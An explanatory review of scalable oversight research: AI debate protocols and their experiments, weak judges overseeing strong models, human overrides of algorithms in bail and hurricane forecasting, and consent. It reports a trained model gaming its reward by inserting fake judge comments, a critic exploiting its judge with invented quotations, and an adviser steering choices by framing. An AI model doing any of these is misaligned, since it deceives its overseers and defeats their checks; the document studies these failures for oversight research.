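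Bob could add up the payments, so he always knew where the mistake was. If he can tell only that a mistake exists somewhere, a lie may be much easier to produce than to refute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and reports that it arose naturally in earlier experiments by Barnes. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes those experiments as debates between people on simple but counterintuitive physics questions.

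One reply is to make Alice write out the whole argument in steps that a careful person could judge one at a time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this approach in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate. They prove that an honest debater can then win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the argument is, so for a long contract, a person would have to look at only a few sentences.

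This approach assumes that the more capable agent can spell out its reasons, which is demanding. A surgeon may be able to justify an operation step by step, but a mind that weighed thousands of considerations at once might not be able to justify its decision that way. Writing out every reason may also take far too long. A computer program, for example, would need documentation that answered every plausible criticism in advance.

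In the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches a question a person can answer. Alice gets a larger reward the further off Bob's estimates turn out to be.

In the example of the ten ranges, Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so the best Alice can do is pick a range at random and say that 90% is too low. That is probably right, but Bob is off by only 10 percentage points, and after another round by only one. An argument whose flaw nobody can find therefore earns Alice almost nothing. Bob needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice, provided that each claim splits into few parts. (The bound on Bob's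 work contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts. That is 64 for two parts but about a billion for ten.)

This protection makes things harder for an honest Alice, because Bob can also give low probabilities to true claims. The method therefore requires arguments to be *stable*. If each claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number, preferably a small one. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug have positive results. A quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4, and a 5% chance of error in each study creates at most a 20% chance of losing the majority. But if an argument fails whenever any one of 1,000 claims fails, ρ can be 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of error in each claim could be enough to defeat the argument.

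The judge will reject a correct argument if Alice can't find a stable version of it. The method therefore gives up some good decisions to avoid accepting bad ones. The theorem's original definition of stability contained an error, which three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, raise a different worry, that debate needs two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. Their method uses a single prover and is meant for cases where a few mistaken human judgments would not change the answer.

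### Testing debate on questions with known answers

Researchers need to know the right answers to score a judge, so they test debate on exam questions, puzzles and settled facts. They create a gap in ability by hiding information from the judge or choosing a weaker one. Most of the judges are AI models, which can give thousands of verdicts cheaply, and the advisers are usually only somewhat better than the judges. Success in these tests is encouraging, but they are very different from a person judging a superintelligence on a question that nobody can answer.

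In the first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, two programs saw a handwritten digit that the judge, a simple image classifier, could not see. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels, which they could not falsify. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the programs chose the pixels, the one arguing for the right digit won 88.9% of the time if its opponent had to name a digit in advance, and 74.4% if it did not. The lower figure is the fairer one to compare with 59.4%, since in that version the judge still considered all ten digits.

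Later experiments used language and often compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for an answer and the judge may ask questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, people debated questions about stories the judges had not read in full. The judges gave probabilities, so they could express uncertainty after a debate. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found gains with AI debaters when the judge could not see the text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had mixed results when nothing was hidden from the judge. This suggests that debate helped partly by bringing out evidence the judge lacked.

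Consultancy was also an easy baseline to beat in these studies. The researchers typically told the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. The same judge would score 75% with an honest adviser who was right 75% of the time. Beating this kind of consultancy therefore doesn't show that debate is better than deferring to a decent adviser.

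### When the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the success of debate depends on the gap in ability between judge and debaters. They had language models of different abilities act as judges and as debaters, and gave each model a chess-style rating for each role. On a set of factual questions, the judges' ratings rose with their general ability, while the debaters' ratings stayed about the same. This is good news for debate, because the more capable debaters were not noticeably better at fooling a judge.

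They then calculated how often oversight would succeed in a chain, where a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. When the final system was 400 rating points above the first judge, the chain would succeed 51.7% of the time with debate, and less often if the final system was more capable than that. (In chess, a player rated 400 points below the opponent scores about 9%.) The chain fails if any step fails, so the risk grows with each step, as it does in a long argument.

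The 51.7% is an extrapolation from models that are now old, so it would be wrong to read it as a forecast. But it is very far from what engineers expect in other fields. Engels and colleagues cite an American aircraft safety standard of fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Irving and colleagues worried that a judge might believe whichever debater agreed with what the judge already thought. A judge who knows the AI system's answer, and expects the system to be right, could similarly favor the debater who defends that answer.

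In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on surgery, two areas of law and the constructed language Lojban. The participants saw an answer to each question from GPT-4, an older model, and were told that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

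The participants with suggestions were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. Both groups would have done about as well by accepting every answer, since GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. On average, research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding nothing is weak evidence when the reader doesn't know where to look, and experts thought only 39% of the suggestions for questions GPT-4 got wrong would help a non-expert find the right answer.

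The main experiment did not test debate, but a preliminary one with 192 people and a weaker model tested a very short form of it. People who only talked with the model were right 69% of the time, compared with 73% for those who also read its arguments for both possible answers and 75% for the model alone.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a well-known 2022 experiment in which people working with an AI model beat both the model and people working alone. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 75% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. The person then scores 30% + 0.7 × 75% = 82.5%, which beats the model, without finding a flaw in any of its arguments. The advantage disappears on questions so hard that the person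 knows none of the answers.

Carro and colleagues tested real debates on people with prior beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know about, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers to a more specific question, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant instead of two debaters, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

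This is some of the best evidence that debate helps people, but it is weaker than the 16-point rise suggests. The judges in the debate group started well below the others, so they had more room to improve. After the arguments, the two groups were about nine points apart. The five experiments with people averaged about a hundred participants, few enough that a nine-point difference could easily be chance. Accuracy on a related question that was not debated rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not statistically significant.

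Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. But when similar judges discussed their answers, minorities with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities with the wrong answer switched to the right one, although the reverse was true in mixed panels.

Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. Experiments with AI judges may therefore be a poor guide to how people would do.

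### When criticism helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when AI judges benefit from debate, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles with nothing hidden from the judge. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution, and another copy said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. The advisers could argue for whatever they believed, which made consultancy a fairer comparison than in the earlier studies.

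Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models, where the judge wrongly accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer bad solutions and rejected about as many good ones as before. In these three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues accept, but it makes sense that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge, since a critic that is no better can add little to the judge's own assessment.

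An update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics. Each score below is the average of the judge's performance on correct solutions and on incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything does badly. One judge that accepted every solution a consultant defended was right 60.8% of the time but scored only 37.8 out of 100.

| Task | Adviser and judge | Solution only | Solution and defence | Solution and criticism | Full debate |
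|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
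| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of these eight cases as gains for debate because they compare it with a consultant who defends the solution. In mathematics, however, that defence made every judge worse, and the smaller gpt-oss model did as well with the bare solution as with a full debate. If debate also had to beat the bare solution, only four of the eight cases would count as gains.

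The last two columns hardly differ. A single criticism gave nearly all the benefit, and letting the advisers answer each other added nothing measurable. This fits poorly with the theory that each reply narrows the dispute until the judge can settle it. These judges may have done little to settle disputes themselves. One Qwen judge was correct in about 87% of cases when the critic was right, but only about 47% when the critic was wrong. The cases that a critic gets wrong are probably harder, which explains part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly accepted whatever the critic said.

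A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this was "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, because the critic was free to agree. Elasky and colleagues conceded that it was not adversarial. Their results are better evidence that a second opinion helps than that adversarial debate does.

### Advisers who try to agree

If two advisers disagree, it may be better to let them settle the matter between themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected 620 difficult exam questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In the cooperative version, the models looked for the point their disagreement depended on and could change their minds. A much weaker model then gave the final answer.

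| Method | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers argue separately | 57.0% |
| Advisers cooperate | 62.1% |
| Always accept the more accurate adviser's answer | 64.6% |

Cooperation clearly beat debate here, but the debates did no better than a coin toss. One of the two advisers was always right, so choosing between their answers at random would have scored 50%. Cooperation did slightly worse than always following the better adviser, though a judge would have to know which adviser that was.

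The judge also had little effect on the result. The advisers nearly always agreed in the end, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues explicitly assume honest advisers. If both advisers had shared a mistake or a reason to mislead, this judge would have accepted their answer anyway. With more capable judges, the order was reversed and debate scored about three points higher, presumably because those judges could learn something from the arguments.

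### Debate as a way of training

Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly for training, in which the systems would learn from the judge's verdicts. So far, researchers have only asked existing models to debate. Training is a harder test, because a system rewarded by a weak judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, a behavior AI researchers call *reward hacking*.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution, and the stronger model received a reward when the weaker one judged the answer correct. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

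Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while the solutions got worse. The model learned to insert fake comments from the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did this in almost every solution. Meanwhile, the judge's reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, rewarded when the judge rejected the solution. The judge then stayed about as accurate as before, and the fake comments did not appear. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap, or only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. In real use, without the answers, nobody would know when to stop training.

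The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every time by writing long criticisms, which the judge favoured. The researchers had to limit its criticisms to 50 to 150 words, which may also prevent it from explaining a subtle error. They expect debate training to usually lead to this kind of exploitation unless something restrains the players.

They also tried a judge that could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. With this judge, a rebuttal from the solver helped, unlike in Elasky and colleagues' tests, and made up for much of the judge's weakness. The solver's mathematics improved even though the debates were poor. The critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question, and the solver answered with capital letters and accusations of its own.

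That improvement may depend on the subject. The weaker model could solve about two thirds of the problems alone, so the gap in ability was small, and a mathematical answer is right or wrong regardless of how well someone defends it. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one when the question has no agreed answer.

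## Decisions with no agreed test, and judges who overrule better ones

Researchers who test judges on mathematics know the right answers, but nobody can prove that a housing policy, a company's strategy or a laboratory's research plan is right. The results of such decisions arrive late, and competent experts may still disagree afterwards about whether the decisions were right.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call the worst cases "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A task is fuzzy if it has no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, though few people could define what a bus looks like. A task is hard to supervise if people's judgments of it are systematically wrong. In the nineteenth century, for example, physicists widely believed, without good evidence,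 that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up this belief only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

Physicists recovered from this mistake because they could keep running experiments. People who decide only once, or whose first serious mistake would be a disaster, can't rely on later results to correct them.

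### Splitting a decision into parts

Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with companies that use AI agents to assess whether their next AI model is safe. Such a company wants to know how likely it is that the new model is secretly pursuing its own aims. It can't test this directly, because doing so would mean giving the model a real chance to do serious harm. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and must decide how much they can infer from the results about the new model.

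The company could split this assessment into smaller questions, as debate does. But some of those will still need judgment, such as how relevant a particular experiment on a weak model is to a much stronger one. Experts could disagree about that as much as about the original question.

Putting the answers back together is also difficult. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and ten studies all clear it. Each study always clears a safe model and clears a dangerous one half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.02%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory, which has a 10% chance of being wrong in a way that makes every study clear a dangerous model. The risk is then about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times higher, even if nobody made a mistake in any single study.

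Bowkis and colleagues think splitting is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. But making each part only slightly easier to judge may not be enough. Suppose a reviewer judges whole plans correctly 60% of the time, and splits a plan into five parts. If one wrong verdict on a part makes the overall verdict wrong, and the errors are independent, the reviewer has to be right about each part more than 90% of the time to beat 60%. At 95% per part, the reviewer would be right about the whole plan 77% of the time. At 85%, this falls to 44%, which is worse than judging the plan without splitting it.

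Splitting therefore helps most when many of the parts have a clear test. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* recommends starting with the research that experiments or formal methods can check, and using it to help automate the rest. This could work if the checkable research produces good tools for judging the rest, but someone still has to decide whether those tools are good.

AI agents may also make mistakes that reviewers are unusually bad at finding. If developers train an agent on reviewers' approval, the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Some may be errors that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model being tested that it is taking a test. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains hidden errors too. Their argument shows how a convincing safety assessment could be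 badly wrong, but not how often this would happen.

### Buying work one cannot assess

Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argues more broadly that people who buy intellectual work they could not do themselves should expect it to go wrong by default. Wentworth's example is a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that this is impossible, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

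The expert in the sketch is at least honest and competent. A client who knows this little could just as easily have hired someone incompetent or willing to hide the problems. The client may also misunderstand good work. Worst of all, the client may not notice a failure, and so have no reason to try again. Much intellectual work is a credence good in this sense. For example, a government with a bad ten-year strategy may never find out what a better one would have achieved.

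Wentworth thinks outsourcing often works when the product is standardised, because other customers have already tried it, or when other experts can tell that a colleague is doing a bad job. Patients benefit from both, since doctors use common treatments and notice some of each other's mistakes. Wentworth also expects most failures to leave the client with something useful, though worse than a good expert would have produced.

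Some unique projects also succeed because the result is easy to recognise. President Kennedy could have offered a prize for landing astronauts on the Moon without knowing how to design a rocket. Louis XV of France could have offered a prize for preventing smallpox, but he had no reliable way to tell which treatments worked. Once doctors can run clinical trials, a buyer who knows little medicine can pay for a vaccine that passes a trial. A new method of testing can therefore let less capable people judge a decision they couldn't reliably judge before.

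A reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied, much as Leike had argued, that checking work is usually easier than producing it. Otherwise, the reviewer added, someone who solved a hard problem would be no better at convincing others than someone who had failed. That seems right, so a cautious client can get some value from an expert, at least when people can follow the expert's argument.

Better tools can make up for some of the client's ignorance. Wentworth recalls a story about pilots who kept retracting the landing gear by mistake while landing, because its lever looked just like the wing-flap lever. Adding a small rubber wheel to the landing-gear lever solved the problem. But whoever designs such a tool has to know which mistakes to prevent, so Wentworth advises clients to learn more about the subject and expects even partial knowledge to help.

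### Judges who overrule an algorithm

A client who distrusts an expert can keep the right to overrule the expert's decisions. Overruling improves results only if the client is right more often than the expert when they disagree. The decisions of American bail judges provide a large real-world test of this.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial and recommended release or detention. The judges could overrule it for any reason. They overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

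To compare the judges with the algorithm, Angelova and colleagues needed to know what detained defendants would have done if released. They could estimate this because the court assigned cases almost at random, so judges saw similar defendants, and some judges released more of them than others. They measured how misconduct varied with a judge's release rate, then extrapolated to an imaginary judge who released everyone. They estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released, compared with 13.8% of those the algorithm would have released. By repeating this at other risk scores, they estimated how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate.

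At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random.

The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants with similar records, but they seem to have made better use of information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

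A court can't reliably identify the good judges and let only them overrule the algorithm, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise, even with hundreds of cases each. The good judges had no more experience than the others, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court might do better to teach all its judges which information is worth considering.

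### Combining people with AI

Experiments in other fields have produced a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

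The average combines two very different results. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, beating the people by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone. The table shows this for two tasks from one set of experiments. The last column shows how often the person or the AI (or both) would be right if their errors were independent, which is the highest accuracy possible from choosing between their answers.

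| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Perfect choice between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

In both tasks, people could have gained a lot by overruling the AI in the right cases. They managed this in the bird task but not in the hotel review task, where they would have done better to accept every AI answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust their own view. If so, the people who are furthest behind the AI at a task benefit least from being able to overrule it.

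These experiments are now old, and most did not involve AI that generates text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on newer systems, almost none of which were in the earlier set. The result was much the same. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone.

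In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. This fits the bail results, where the best judges contributed information that the algorithm lacked. A person who reviews the same evidence as a better decision-maker has much less to add.

None of these studies covers decisions with no agreed test, because each study needed a right answer or a measurable result. People probably don't become better at overruling when they get less feedback. But an AI system may also have less of an advantage on these decisions, since its developers can't easily train it on decisions that nobody can score. The evidence is therefore a reason to doubt that human overrides will help with such decisions, but not a reason to assume that the AI is right.

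### The 2026 hurricane season

Hurricane forecasters get much quicker feedback than bail judges, because a storm's path is known within days. In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center began using a Google DeepMind model in its official forecasts (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). That season the model predicted storm tracks most accurately, and the official forecast came second (Local 10, *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game*, 2026).

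The forecasters kept the final say in 2026, and the model again predicted storm tracks better than they did. Through 6 September, its five-day track forecasts were up to 30% better than theirs, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The two predicted storm strength about equally well. Three days before Hurricane Isaias struck Destin, Florida, in October, the model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The older physics-based models predicted landfall too far west and at least a day late. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that in mid-October the model's track forecasts were still more accurate than the official ones over the season so far.

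The forecasters could see the model's predictions and could have matched its accuracy by copying them, but they had a reason not to. A computer model may move a storm's predicted path back and forth every six or twelve hours, and officials can't keep ordering and cancelling evacuations. The Hurricane Center therefore changes its forecasts gradually and accepts that this makes them somewhat less accurate.

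When Hurricane Lowell passed close to Hawaii in September, the model's errors were smaller overall than the official forecast's, but its early forecasts jumped around while the official ones moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

So the Center's lower accuracy doesn't prove that its forecasters are making bad decisions. But a program could also produce steady forecasts by smoothing the model's output. The published comparisons use the raw model. To find out whether the forecasters add anything, researchers would have to compare them with a smoothed version of the model on both accuracy and steadiness.

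### When people stop checking

People can also make the opposite mistake and approve whatever the better decider proposes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows mathematically that this can happen even if nobody is lazy or confused. In its model, workers decide how much to check an AI system's output by weighing the effort against the harm an undetected error would do to them personally.

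Suppose a check takes $5 of a worker's time and catches 60% of errors. An uncaught error costs the worker $100 and the employer $1,000. If *e* is the AI's error rate, checking is worthwhile for the worker only when *e* × 0.6 × $100 is more than $5, so the worker stops checking once the error rate falls below about 8.3%. The employer would want checks to continue until the rate fell below about 0.83%.

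| AI's error rate | Does the worker check? | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 4% |
| 8% | No | 8% |
| 5% | No | 5% |
| 3% | No | 3% |

The AI has to become more than twice as accurate before the employer is better off than at the start. Small differences between workers can matter just as much. With an error rate of 10%, a worker who catches 51% of errors will check and let through 4.9%, while one who catches 49% won't check and will let through all 10%. Employers can encourage checking by making it easier or by increasing workers' penalties for errors, but a better AI system alone may lead to more errors getting through for a while.

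Review also becomes less reliable when there is more work than reviewers can read. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, models a software team that can review a fixed number of changes, say 100 a week. Each change relies on five facts about the project, each with a 5% chance of being out of date, and a reviewer notices 80% of the changes that rely on an outdated fact. At 100 changes a week, about 4.5 such changes get past the reviewers. If AI agents produce 1,000 a week, the team can read only a tenth of them, and about 208 get through, 46 times as many. These figures are only illustrative, and an outdated fact doesn't always lead to a wrong change. The team could avoid the problem by limiting the agents to 100 changes a week, but it would lose most of the benefit of using them.

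Field evidence suggests that blame also affects how closely people follow advice. Albright studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because a judge who followed the algorithm would get less of the blame for a mistake. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to normal afterwards. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so public scrutiny made the judges follow the algorithm more often without noticeably improving their decisions.

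### Accuracy and entitlement

The only reason given so far for letting a weaker judge overrule a better decider is to improve the decisions. But people often think a decision belongs to someone because it concerns that person's life or depends on their values. Similarly, Gholinejad argues that an AI agent could predict the consequences of a choice better than any engineer and still not be entitled to make it, because the project's owners are accountable for the trade-offs.

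Medicine is a good test case because many legal systems let a competent adult refuse even life-saving treatment. Baron and Hershey's experiment described a heart operation that raises a 55-year-old man's life expectancy from 65 to 70 but kills 8% of patients. Suppose the figures are right, the surgeon recommends the operation, and three patients refuse.

The first patient wants to be sure of attending a daughter's wedding next month and prefers to live with the pain until then. This patient accepts everything the surgeon says and has made no mistake, because knowing more about hearts doesn't make the surgeon a better judge of how much the wedding matters.

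The second patient refuses because they believe that most people die in this operation. That is a factual mistake, and the surgeon should try to correct it. If the patient still refuses after a clear explanation, the surgeon may reasonably ask whether they can understand the information.

The third patient understands the risks, wants to live longer, and admits that the operation is probably the best way to do so, but is too frightened to have it. Refusing is a bad decision by the patient's own standards. If accuracy were all that mattered, the surgeon should operate anyway. Most people would think that wrong, which suggests that a patient's right to refuse doesn't depend on deciding well.

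The third patient's objection to being cut open would be just as strong if the surgeon were never wrong, so the right to refuse is not only about accuracy in the long run. There are good long-run reasons for the right too, since doctors who could operate on unwilling patients would sometimes misjudge them, and frightened people might avoid hospitals. But those reasons would weaken as doctors got better at judging what their patients want.

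Entitlement has limits, though. The consequences of a bail decision fall on the defendant and the public, not on the judge. The judge's authority comes only from the law, which, in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge there who overrules the algorithm has to show that the decision was more accurate than the algorithm's, and can't defend it by appealing to personal values.

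The bail study also shows how to separate questions of value from questions of fact in practice. How many defendants to release is partly a question of values, because it means weighing the liberty of people who have not been convicted against the harm that some of them will do. Which defendants are the riskiest is a question of fact. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so they left the rate to the judge and tested only how well the judge identified the riskiest defendants. A legislature could similarly set the release rate and let the better predictor rank the defendants.

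The same division applies to hurricanes. If an evacuation costs $20 million and would prevent $200 million of harm if the storm hit, officials should order it when the chance of a hit is above 10%. A better model helps them estimate whether the chance is 5% or 15%, but it can't determine how much money they should spend to save a life.

A long-term policy or research plan is harder to divide this way. People disagree about the facts partly because they disagree about what matters, and they may not know what they want until they see the results. So an adviser who appears to be answering a factual question may also be settling a question of values.

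### Consent to what one does not understand

Patients can consent to an operation without understanding it as well as the surgeon does, but they need to know what it could mean for them, such as their chance of survival, how long recovery will take and what will happen if they do nothing. Under English law, patients have the capacity to decide if they can understand, remember and weigh the relevant information and communicate a choice, and an unwise choice isn't proof that they lack it.

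A person can consent to a far more capable agent's plan without following the reasoning behind it, if someone can describe the consequences in terms the person cares about. A voter can understand that a pension reform will reduce their income at 70 by a tenth without understanding the actuarial model. It would be much harder to explain a plan that would gradually change who holds power in a country in ways people don't yet have words for. If that plan included the pension reform, a voter who agreed to it after hearing only about the pension would not have consented to the rest.

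People sometimes consent in advance to decisions they won't understand. Before an operation, a patient may allow the surgeon to deal with whatever turns up, within agreed limits that the patient understands. People could give a more capable agent similar permission, but this would mean little if they couldn't tell when it had exceeded the limits, or couldn't stop it if it did.

Refusing often takes less understanding than agreeing. A patient with heart pain who turns down an operation knows roughly what living with the pain is like, because they already do. But this helps only when the consequences of doing nothing are familiar. Someone who refuses a treatment for a new disease may understand the refusal no better than the treatment. A country that rejects a plan to stop an epidemic may also harm people who had no say in the decision.

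Even an accurate description can take a decision away from the person making it. A surgeon can tell a patient that 92% of people survive the operation or that 8% die from it, and some patients will choose differently depending on which they hear. An adviser who could predict each patient's reaction could get whichever answer it wanted without saying anything false. The patient could still refuse, but the adviser would in effect have made the choice. A second adviser who wanted the opposite answer might help by describing the same facts differently. If the patient's choice then changed, the patient would at least learn that the wording was affecting it.
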